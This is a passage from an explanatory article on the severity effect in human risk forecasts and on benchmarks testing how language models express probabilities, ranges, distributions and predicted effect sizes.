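| Malaysia | – | – | 23 | No | 52% |

The shares near 50% are not evidence of a severity effect, because someone whose clicks varied at random would be about as likely to choose higher rows for severe impacts as for minor ones.

The pilot found an effect in the Philippines but not in Indonesia, and the main study found the reverse. Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the main study found no effect in Malaysia and the Philippines because those surveys were in English, which was not the participants' first language. But the Philippine pilot, which did find an effect, was also in English.

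Another difference in the materials fits the results better. The Philippine pilot and the main surveys in Indonesia and Vietnam listed rainfall amounts next to the impacts, which may have made the severity more obvious. The Indonesian pilot and the Malaysian survey, which was about river flooding, did not. The main Philippine study is an exception, since it listed rainfall amounts and found no effect. But its recruitment email accidentally included the research questions, so participants may have known what to avoid. The Malaysian and Philippine samples were also small enough that chance could have affected their results.

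The researchers then compared the row and column each participant chose. In every country, people who rated an impact as more severe also tended to rate it as more likely. This is weaker evidence because it can't show which judgement influenced the other. The pilot's analysis of this relation left out the likelihood stated in the scenario, so forecasters who saw a more probable flood as more severe would have produced the same correlation.

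### Why it can make sense to overstate a disaster

Weber explains the severity effect by the consequences of being wrong. Someone who underestimates their chance of skin cancer may skip check-ups and die, while someone who overestimates it has a few unnecessary check-ups and is then relieved. When errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, the loss function is asymmetric, and people have a reason to err in the less harmful direction.

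The quantile loss, used earlier to score forecasts, shows how large the adjustment should be. If each percentage point of error has a fixed cost, the cheapest number to report is a quantile of what the forecaster believes about the chance:

level of the quantile = cost of underestimating ÷ (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating)

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a flood is between 20% and 40%, and finds every value in that range equally plausible. If overestimating and underestimating are equally bad, the best number to report is 30%. If underestimating is nine times as bad, the best number is the 90% quantile, which is 38%. The adjustment shrinks as the forecaster becomes surer of the chance, and however bad underestimating is, it never justifies reporting more than 40%. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, the best number to report would still be 30%.

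People can distort estimates of size in the same way when overestimating and underestimating have unequal consequences. In Weber's example, a mechanic values a used Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. Someone who trusts the mechanic more might put its true value at $2,150. A buyer, who worries about paying too much, might lower that estimate to $2,025, while a seller might raise it to $2,275.

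Weber points out that the theory can be tested. The severity effect should disappear if overestimating and underestimating are equally harmful, and reverse if overestimating is more harmful. Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that overestimating could be more harmful for red weather warnings, which are expensive and disruptive, so forecasters might understate a likelihood to avoid issuing one.

### Whether the forecasters made a mistake

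A forecaster who can report only a likelihood may have to exaggerate it to draw attention to a disaster. The participants in Southeast Asia didn't need to, because they could show the severity by choosing a column. Also moving up a row to a higher likelihood counts the severity twice, as the worried adviser does by reporting a 1% chance of a loss as 5%.

Liefgreen and colleagues found that aiming for a particular warning colour, which sometimes requires a higher row, was not a key cause of the effect. UK Met Office guidance treats 10–30% as very low and 30–50% as low, so participants could reasonably put a likelihood of 20–40% in either row. That would justify any single choice, but not regularly choosing the higher row for severe impacts.

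A better defence is that forecasters may have used the rows to show how unusual the risk was, since severe impacts are rarer than minor ones. A 40% chance is high for something that normally happens 20% of the time but low for something that normally happens 60% of the time. Liefgreen and colleagues consider this use sensible as long as everyone knows that the rows have that meaning. But they also cite later work from their group in which the effect remained when base rates were held constant.

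If the forecasters raised the likelihood on purpose, they should have recognized the strategy when asked about it. Liefgreen and colleagues showed them a warning for a minor impact with a low likelihood, then asked how they would warn about a severe impact with the same likelihood. The forecasters could change only the impact column or also move up a row to a higher likelihood. Only 17% to 19% chose to move up a row in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, and 32% did in Vietnam. The habits they reported were also unrelated to the warnings they had given. This counts against a deliberate strategy, although the researchers caution that they didn't design these questions as a thorough test of self-awareness.

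Even a well-meant exaggeration can harm people who use the forecast, because some lose more than others by taking precautions. Suppose the chance of a flood is 30% and the forecaster reports 50%. A family that can easily move its car to higher ground should do so either way. A factory that should close only when the chance is above 40% would close unnecessarily. Liefgreen and colleagues therefore think forecasts should ideally be calibrated and show no severity effect. They add that forecasters rarely have perfectly calibrated probabilities, and that leaning towards caution is a rational response to that uncertainty.

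In this experiment, though, participants had received the likelihood as a numerical range. The higher rows were probably wrong as statements of likelihood, even if they might have persuaded more people to prepare.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* offers a way to account for the costs without changing the probabilities. This 2025 framework scores the forecast for each severity column separately and, on average, penalizes missed events more than false alarms. Separate forecasts would also let a forecaster say that a storm is very likely to cause minor damage and less likely to cause significant damage. A forecaster who can tick only one cell in the grid has to leave out one of these.

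### When someone else reads the warning

Liefgreen and colleagues also asked participants in the main study to read completed grids and estimate the likelihood as a percentage. They gave higher percentages for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same row. The difference was significant at every likelihood level in Indonesia and Vietnam, at the medium and high levels in Malaysia, and at none in the Philippines. In Indonesia and Vietnam, forecasters therefore judged severe impacts more likely both when they wrote warnings and when they read them.

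An early warning of a severe impact also had a lasting influence in those two countries. Participants chose higher likelihood rows when the forecast had changed from a severe impact to a less serious one than when it had changed from a minor impact to the same final forecast.

Probabilities can rise as people pass them on for reasons other than severity. Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024), in *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, ran four studies in which one group turned a probability word into a number, the next turned that number into a word, and so on for five to seven groups. The probabilities rose along the chain for severe, harmless and positive events. Harris and colleagues think that talking about an event draws attention to the possibility that it will happen. To demonstrate a severity effect, the rise for a severe event therefore has to be larger than the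 rise for a milder event with the same starting probability.

### Language models and medical risks

Language models might learn the severity effect from human writing, but the evidence so far is indirect. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) wrote questions a patient might ask about ten probability words, varying the severity of the medical condition and whether the patient sounded anxious. In March 2025, they put these questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

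When the models weren't instructed to give a number, they often didn't. ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its answers, Gemini in 93.0%, Grok in 76.1% and Claude in 30.9%. The odds of a missing number were 3.25 times as high for severe conditions and 4.63 times as high with anxious wording. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen, so multiplying them by 3.25 would raise the share of answers without a number from 50% to about 76%. Patients with the most serious conditions are therefore the least likely to learn what "rare" or "common" means as a percentage, though a missing number doesn't imply that the model treats a severe illness as more likely.

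In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues asked the models for a single probability. The table shows some of the results for mild conditions and calm wording. The human averages come from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), and the official ranges come from European Commission guidelines for describing side effects.

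| Word | People's average | Official range | Average of four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| Common | 58.7% | 1–10% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Possible | 43.3% | none | 30.0% | 13.8%, 55.5% |
| Likely | 71.9% | none | 69.1% | 66.8%, 74.2% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models' interpretations are closer to the public's than to the official ones. That is true of most words, but Claude's 16.5% for "common" is much closer to the official limit of 10% than to the public's 58.7%. All four models would still greatly overestimate the chance of a side effect that a leaflet calls "rare", and their average of 4.2% is 42 times the top of the official range.

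For 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word, the probability the model gave changed significantly with clinical severity or anxious wording. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 40 tests, so context clearly affected the probabilities. But the count combines both influences and may include decreases as well as increases, so it doesn't show that the models gave higher probabilities for worse conditions.

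The count also doesn't show that the changes were large. Gemini gave exactly 20% for "unlikely" every time in the mild, calm version. When answers vary so little, a change of one or two percentage points can be statistically significant.

### Probability words without an outcome

Newer models read probability words much as people do when the words stand alone. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". *When Probably Isn't Enough*, from USC's Information Sciences Institute, describes an earlier comparison of 17 phrases that found gaps between people and older systems such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

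For the other expressions, the 19 models tended to give higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. So if a model calls a side effect "unlikely", a patient may imagine a lower chance than the number the model would give. The bias was about 2 percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but this small difference may be due to chance.

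The prompts mentioned no outcome, so these results can't show a severity effect, but they provide a baseline for detecting one. In questions about mild illnesses, the four models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave "possible" an average of 30%, compared with the baseline of 51%. The mildness of the illnesses could explain the gap, but so could differences between the models and prompts.

A test of severity in models would need the same control for base rates as the human experiments. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models give the same word a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they rate as true, and that this bias was much larger than in people. Comparing a common cold with a rare cancer would therefore mix severity with plausibility. The island scenario avoids this because a researcher can add or remove the cliffs without changing the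 chance that the sea will rise.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models can convert a numerical probability into a word and back. GPT-5.5 came within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models had average errors above 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. These averages don't include the direction of the errors, so they don't show whether probabilities rise when models pass them on, as they did in the human chains.

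## Tests of the ranges and distributions that language models give

A language model can answer a numerical question with a range or a distribution instead of a single probability. Researchers can count how often the true value falls inside the model's ranges to see whether they are too narrow or too wide. They can also ask the model for the chance that the value exceeds each of several thresholds and check whether the answers fit one distribution.

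### Ranges for 1,000 news questions

Most forecasting benchmarks for language models ask yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Qin and Andriushchenko built QuantSightBench to test forecasts of amounts. Its 1,000 questions come from news articles, and one asks how large the 2025 silver shortage would be (117.6 million ounces). The articles with the answers appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, after the training data of all 11 models tested ended. A few questions may still test memory. One published example asks how much annual climate finance rich countries have agreed to provide by 2035, which governments settled in November 2024.

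Each model gave 90% prediction intervals in three settings: with the question alone, with background information, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles. Background information generally improved the ranges. The search tool improved them further, especially for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These are the results with the search tool for eight of the models:

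| Model | Share of true values inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

All 11 models were overconfident. Even Gemini's ranges missed the true value about twice as often as they should have. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors, so models released since the study may do better still.

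Models with better coverage didn't always have better interval scores, which also penalize wide ranges and the size of a miss. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges and still missed almost a third of the answers, so part of its problem was where it placed the ranges.

The models did respond to the confidence level in the prompt. When the prompt didn't specify 90%, coverage fell to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. In another comparison, three models widened their ranges when the requested level rose from 80% to 90% and 95%, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew with the level.

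The ranges were also wider where the errors were larger, as they should be. But Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value, and dividing both by the same number produces some of this pattern automatically. Suppose a model gives the range 50 to 150 for two questions, and the answers turn out to be 20 and 200. The relative width is 5 for the first question and 0.5 for the second. The relative error, measured from the midpoint of 100, is 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Larger relative errors appear to go with wider relative ranges, even though the model gave the same range twice.

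### Why coverage falls for large quantities

Most models' ranges included the correct answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10. When the answer was above 100,000, most models' ranges included it less than 65% of the time, and several models' ranges included it less than half the time. The models may be confusing confidence with size, treating large quantities as more certain, but there are also simpler explanations.

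Questions with large answers may just be harder. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 10, a range from 2 to 6 includes half the possible values, but a company's annual revenue has far more possible values. Coverage also fell from about 86% on questions where the models searched once to 65% where they searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because the models searched more when a question was difficult. If so, the models failed to widen their ranges enough for difficult questions, whatever the size of the answer.

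A model may also have a poor sense of scale, the explanation Qin and Andriushchenko favour. It might mix up thousands and millions, or not know whether a typical budget is closer to $10 million or $100 million. Such a model would misjudge size without confusing it with confidence. The interval scores for the largest answers fit this explanation, exceeding 10 for most models and reaching 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about 7 for the better models over all questions. The score uses logarithms. If they are natural, a range that misses by a factor of a thousand adds about 138 points, so a few mistakes with units could account for most of the average.

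Grouping the answers by their true value also makes large outcomes look harder to forecast, for the same reason as in the forecaster's dilemma. For example, a calibrated forecaster might give a 90% range of 100 to 100,000 for each of 100 questions, with 90 answers falling inside the range, five below it and five above it. The ranges cover 90% of all the answers but none of those above 100,000.

This effect is much smaller when the rough scale of the answer is clear from the question. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a calibrated forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, or a factor of two. If both are normally distributed, the forecaster's 90% ranges would cover 91% of average-sized answers and 88% of answers two standard deviations above average. Grouping by true value therefore probably explains only a few points of the fall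 in QuantSightBench, and it can't explain the low coverage over all questions.

Researchers could separate these explanations by grouping the existing answers by forecast size instead of actual size, since the prompt also asked each model for a median. They could also ask the same question in dollars and in millions of dollars. If bigger numbers made a model more confident, its range would be proportionally narrower in dollars, even though the quantity is the same. Without such a test, the fall in coverage is weak evidence that models confuse confidence with size.

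### Distributions for unpublished averages

OpenEstimate, the benchmark by Renda and colleagues, tests the whole distributions that models give. It consists of 178 statistics calculated from data on jobs, company funding and health. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers chose such criteria at random so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers.

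The model had to choose a distribution and state its parameters. The options were a normal distribution, a beta distribution for proportions, and a lognormal distribution for positive quantities with a long upper tail. According to the prompt, the spread should express uncertainty about the average, not variation between individuals.

This format can cause huge errors of size even when a model's underlying estimate is reasonable. The first parameter of a lognormal distribution is the logarithm of the median, so a median of $30 requires a value of about 3.4. A model that enters 30 instead has forecast a median of about $10 trillion. The prompt included a warning about this mistake.

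Renda and colleagues compared the models with estimates from a few randomly chosen records. This table shows how often the central estimate from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was closer to the truth than the estimate from the records:

| Records in the sample | Jobs | Company funding | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.0% | 50.8% | 74.3% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 50.8% | 59.5% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
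| 30 | 8.7% | 50.8% | 37.8% |

Overall, the models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates from five records. The results for company funding hardly changed with the sample size, probably because funding varies so much between companies that even 30 records give a poor estimate of the average. The model's distribution was more useful when combined with data: starting from it and then adding the records gave a better estimate than the records alone in 50% to 82% of cases.

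On CRPS, which scores the whole distribution, o4-mini did about as well as estimates from five records for company funding, 17% worse for health and 142% worse for jobs. Renda and colleagues also tested whether o4-mini and GPT-4o did better when asked for five quantiles, or for a mean and standard deviation, instead of the distribution's parameters, and they varied the system prompt, temperature and amount of reasoning. None of these changes made an important difference for either model.

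### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

In OpenEstimate, language models gave distributions that were too narrow for company funding and health but too wide for jobs, so they weren't always overconfident. They also tended to overestimate, since more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions. A wider distribution was a good sign of a larger error only for the health data.

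There is much more evidence of overconfidence. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, drawn partly from the same sources as OpenEstimate. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The figure was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

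The wording of the questions may have contributed to this result. In a sample prompt, the model is asked for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey of 1,000 people, a confidence interval normally extends about 3 percentage points either side of the result, because it covers only the error from surveying a sample. A model might give a range of that width even if it had little basis for choosing between 20% and 40% as the true figure. It would then be giving the sampling error of a survey instead of its own uncertainty about the answer. Hobor and colleagues didn't compare wordings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

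More reasoning didn't reliably help. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, more reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but coverage didn't improve significantly. In QuantSightBench, it raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best with a medium amount of reasoning.

Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence. They used 30% of the questions to estimate how much wider a model's ranges needed to be, then widened its ranges on the other questions by that factor. Coverage rose to close to 95% in most cases. This method works whenever the new questions resemble the old ones, even if the original widths were uninformative, so the improved coverage doesn't show that the models gave wider ranges when the answers were more uncertain.

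A model's internal activations may contain more information about spread than its written answer does. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports that a small program could use these activations to predict how widely the model's sampled numbers would vary. The program predicted variation among the model's own answers, not among real outcomes.

### Better on chance but worse on size

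More capable models can forecast chances better but distributions worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes tests with yes-or-no and numerical questions about the same simulated worlds. More capable models scored better on the yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of 0.45 across 27 models. On the matching numerical questions at a long horizon, they had worse continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), with a correlation of −0.42.

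This reversal comes from the choice of score, not the format of the question. When the researchers calculated Brier scores at single thresholds from the same numerical forecasts, the more capable models looked better again, with a correlation of 0.50 across 28 models. The more capable models lost most on the upper tail, the part of the distribution that covers the largest outcomes. The researchers also found the problem in simulated epidemics and real-world data.

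Forecast A had the same weakness when the gain turned out to be 12 dollars. The more capable models may have known less about extreme outcomes, so the reversal doesn't mean that they confused chance with size. But an evaluator who concluded from the Brier scores alone that these models were better at forecasting amounts would be confusing the two.

### The chance of passing each threshold

Asking about several thresholds tests the connection between chance and size directly, because only the size changes between questions. An outcome above 20 is also above 10, so the chance of exceeding 20 can't be higher than the chance of exceeding 10. The difference is the chance of an outcome between 10 and 20. For forecast B, the chances are 50% and 31%, which leaves 19% for that range. Answers of 50% and 60% would imply a chance of minus 10%. With enough thresholds, the answers describe the whole outcome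 distribution, and researchers can check them for consistency without waiting for the outcome.

Putting the chances in the right order is only a minimum requirement. A model that ignored size completely and gave 60% for every threshold would pass, even though its answers would imply that the outcome could never fall between any two thresholds.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested a more general version of this rule, that an event can't be more likely than another event it implies. Forecasts from o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, broke the rule on 27% of question sets based on forecasting websites and 18% of those based on news articles, not counting small violations.

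Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested thresholds specifically. They wrote ten series of questions with six thresholds each and asked three models for the probabilities. These are some of the answers from separate chats:

| Model | Event | Chance at easier threshold | Chance at stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least 70% or 75% of Donbass | 60% | 80% |
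| Gemma 4 31B | Russia controls at least 70% or 75% of Donbass | 70% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nvidia's share price closes below $150 or $140 | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Nvidia's share price closes below $140 or $130 | 30% | 60% |

The researchers also tested whether the chances of an event and its opposite added up to 100%, and whether rewording a question changed the answer. When they asked the related questions in separate chats, almost every model broke each of the three rules in more than half of the cases. When they asked them all in one chat, Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 cases and Gemma in one.

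The figures for separate chats may exaggerate the problem. A series of six thresholds contains 15 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order counted as a violation, however small the difference. Some thresholds were very close together, such as valuations of $1.7 trillion and $1.75 trillion for the AI company Anthropic. Because the models' answers were partly random, two nearly equal probabilities could easily end up in the wrong order. The single chat, on the other hand, made the test easier. The thresholds came in order and the earlier answers were visible, so a model could pass by never giving a higher number than the one before.

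*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the violations were. GPT-5.1, with a web search tool, answered series of related questions in which each event implied the next. Its probabilities were in the wrong order by an average of 1.9 percentage points per step, counting steps in the right order as zero. That average could come from many small violations or from a few as large as those in Gemini's answers about Donbass.

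### Why the answers don't fit together

Random variation explains some of the inconsistency but probably not all of it. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1, ordering violations fell by 53%. Averaging that many runs divides random variation by about 3.2. If that variation followed a bell curve and the underlying probabilities were in the right order, violations should have fallen by at least 68%.

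In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found even less randomness in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They showed it a stock's returns over the past 60 days and asked about the next day's return, measured in standard deviations. Thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges. These can be combined into 14 events, such as "below 0" or "between −1 and 1", and the model answered a separate query about each. Over five repetitions, 95% of its answers stayed the same, yet its answers about the 14 events often didn't fit a single distribution.

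In one case, the model gave 40.00% for a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% for one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% for one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the third. Someone who could bet at these odds would profit whatever the stock did, which economists call a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by how far the answers were from the nearest set that fits one distribution. Here, moving each of the three answers by 1.11 points would make them fit.

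One study compared 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on 100 cases. The average distance was 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. Together with the single-chat results of Filbry and colleagues, this suggests that models can apply the rules of probability when they get related questions together. When the questions arrive separately, as when someone asks a chatbot about one threshold today and another tomorrow, the model works out each probability from scratch, and nothing ensures that they agree.

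Irrelevant information made GPT-OSS-120B's separate answers less consistent. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the prompt had this effect, and the user's optimism about the stock had a larger one. The model may have mixed the 70% into its forecasts, but the increased inconsistency doesn't show whether the answers moved towards that number.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. A forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. Among the 15 models, the more coherent ones were usually also more accurate. Chen and Li found an exception in their invented worlds, where a small model called Kev was the most accurate of four systems overall but the least consistent on one test. Its probability for an event differed from the sum of its probabilities for the categories that make up the event by 36 percentage points on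 average, compared with 18 for Jev. That test used categories instead of thresholds, so it doesn't show how Kev would handle size.

Forcing the answers into order can also hide the problem. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1 point and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5. The smallest correction changes both to 45%, which leaves no chance of a win by at least 1 point but less than 5. In their tests, such corrections removed every ordering violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Training a second model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them together reduced violations by 83% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

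These studies show that a model's separate answers about chance can't always be combined into a forecast of size. None of them shows that models tend to give larger outcomes higher chances. Showing that would require the chances to rise with the threshold more often than they rise when a model answers the same question twice.

### The missing chance-margin test

No published study seems to give language models the task that Urminsky and colleagues gave people, which was to estimate a candidate's vote share from their chance of winning, or the reverse. The closest is *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024). The researchers prompted four sizes of Llama 3.2, a family of open models from Meta, to predict a candidate's vote share in a US state as a whole number from 0 to 100, then used the probability the model assigned to each number to build a distribution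 of vote shares.

The prompt didn't include a question about the chance of winning, but in a two-candidate race that chance is the total probability of all vote shares above 50%. Researchers could compare this total with the chance the model gives when they ask for it directly. They could also tell a model that a candidate has a 75% chance of winning and ask for the candidate's vote share. An estimate of about 60%, like the one people gave, would be the same mistake.

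## Tests of whether language models predict the direction and the size of effects

People also ask language models to predict the effect of a change, for example whether a merger will raise hospital prices. An effect is the difference between what happens with the change and what would have happened without it. It has a direction, up or down, and a size. A model can correctly predict that prices will rise and still be badly wrong about how much.

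### Measuring sign and size separately

Sign accuracy is the share of predictions that have the same sign as the true effect. The size ratio is the predicted size divided by the true size, ignoring signs. Absolute error is the distance between the predicted effect and the true effect, in the effect's units. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the true effects.

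Suppose four policies change a town's employment rate by −2, 1, 3 and 6 percentage points, and three forecasters predict these effects:

| Predictions | Sign accuracy | Size ratio | Correlation | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, 2, 6, 12 | 100% | 2 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0 | undefined | 3.0 |
| −2, −1, 3, 6 | 75% | 1 | 0.96 | 0.5 |

The first forecaster doubled every effect. Its predictions have perfect sign accuracy and correlate perfectly with the true effects, but they are no closer to the truth than predicting no effect. The third forecaster got a sign wrong and has a lower correlation, but its error is a sixth of the first forecaster's.

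If a forecaster exaggerates every effect by the same factor, a few known results are enough to estimate that factor and correct the other predictions. Correcting a forecaster who doubles some effects and halves others is much harder.

Exaggeration also does more harm when some of the signs are wrong. Suppose all true effects have the same size, and a forecaster gets the sign right with probability p but always predicts k times the true size, where k is at least 1. Measured in multiples of the true size, the expected error is

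p × (k − 1) + (1 − p) × (k + 1) = k + 1 − 2p

Predicting zero gives an error of 1. If the forecaster gets the sign right with probability p and exaggerates effects by a factor of k, its error is lower than that only if k is below 2p. The factor must therefore be below 2 if the sign is always right, and below 1.28 if the sign is right 64% of the time.

None of these measures includes the forecaster's confidence. To test whether a model confuses confidence with size, researchers would need both its stated chance that an effect is positive and its prediction of the effect's size, and would have to check whether it exaggerates size more when it is more confident. A correlation between confidence and predicted size wouldn't be enough, because a larger effect is more likely to be positive if the uncertainty is the same. The studies below don't make this comparison, so the inflated effects they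 found show that the models' size predictions are poorly calibrated but don't establish that the models confuse size with confidence.

### Changing one thing in a simulated world

In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of effects in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations expand, trade and fight. They saved games partway through, then continued each one with and without a single change. The 11 kinds of change included altering a treasury, destroying a city and making a civilization more aggressive.

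Each model read a history of the game and forecast quantities such as population or the number of military units, both for the unchanged game and for the changed one. The difference between its two median forecasts was its predicted effect. For each kind of change, the researchers then calculated

score = 1 − (sum of absolute errors ÷ sum of true effect sizes)

Exact predictions score 1. Predicting no effect scores 0, and so does doubling every effect. These are some of the results from the main setting, in which the models could see every civilization:

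| Model | Right sign | Median size ratio | Middle half of size ratios | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 0.86 | 0.33 to 1.61 | −0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.46 to 2.00 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | 1.04 | 0.58 to 2.50 | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 64% | 1.31 | 0.67 to 3.00 | −0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 1.60 | 1.00 to 2.72 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 77% | 0.76 | 0.22 to 1.58 | +0.13 |

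The sign column leaves out predictions of no change, and the ratios cover only predictions with the right sign. The score covers all predictions and also penalizes missing answers.

All 11 models predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 59% to 69% of cases, but all scored worse than they would have by predicting no effect. This included GLM-5.3, the best of the 11 at forecasting quantities in unchanged games, so skill at ordinary forecasting didn't ensure accurate predictions of effects.

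The models' typical predictions were often about the right size, but individual predictions varied widely. Among predictions with the right sign, between 17% and 35% were more than twice the true effect, depending on the model, and between 9% and 33% were less than half of it. GLM-5.3's median ratio of predicted to true effect was 1, so shrinking all its predictions by the same factor would correct some and worsen others. GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerated more consistently, with a median ratio of 1.6. This is above the limit of 1.28 for a forecaster with 64% sign accuracy, which helps to explain its low score.

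Some of this error comes from the game. Changing a saved game also changes the random numbers it uses afterwards, so the two versions differ partly by luck. Li and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster who knew the underlying effects would get only about 71% of signs right and score 0.39. The models' sign accuracy is therefore better than it looks. (The assisted version of GPT-5.6 Sol could reach 77% because it predicted no change in a third of cases, which don't count.)

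Luck also inflates the size ratios when the true effect is tiny. Removing roughly the smallest quarter of effects lowered the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's right-sign predictions that were more than double the true effect from 34% to 24%. But luck can't explain the negative scores, because a model could have scored zero by predicting no effect.

### Reactions to changes that hardly matter

Li and colleagues also tested placebo changes, which were too small or too irrelevant to matter much. In one example, the real change raised a civilization's aggression by 90 points, while the placebo raised it by 3. Most models shifted their forecasts about as much after placebos as after real changes. In the benchmark's units, GPT-5.6 Sol's average shift was 0.17 for both, and Claude Opus 5's was 0.07 for real changes and 0.06 for placebos.

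The researchers conclude that the models overreact to being told about a change. Random variation between answers could produce part of this pattern. If a model forecasts 40 military units in one answer and 43 in another by chance, the benchmark counts a predicted effect of 3. Asking for the unchanged forecast twice would show how much of the shift is noise. The assisted version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered its questions in sequence and coordinated its forecasts for the changed and unchanged games. This may be why its forecasts barely moved after placebos, although its manual and tools may also have helped.

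The models expressed uncertainty by giving five quantiles for each forecast, but the effect scores use only the medians. Using the other quantiles wouldn't fully capture a model's confidence in an effect, because they describe the future level of a quantity, not the effect of the change. A gift of 100 gold could have an almost certain effect on a treasury whose future level is very hard to predict. Measuring that confidence would require the models to give a range or probability for the effect itself.

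### Simulated answers to survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different material, then compare the groups' average answers. A language model can simulate the participants, and the difference between the simulated groups' averages is its predicted effect.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 US survey experiments that contained 476 effects. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters. The later published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

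A correlation of 0.85 means the predictions could account for about 72% (0.85²) of the variation in effects after the best possible rescaling. The correlation doesn't show whether they needed rescaling. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) cites this work among studies in which simulations got the direction of effects right but inflated their size.

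Li and Ji tested whether simulations that give more realistic answers also predict effects more accurately. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries read either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each simulated these people from their profiles. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a task in which participants could earn trees for planting, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

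| | Language models | Simple regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in one person's answers | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 23.0 to 23.7 points |
| Average error in the effect of a message | 8.7 to 9.4 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

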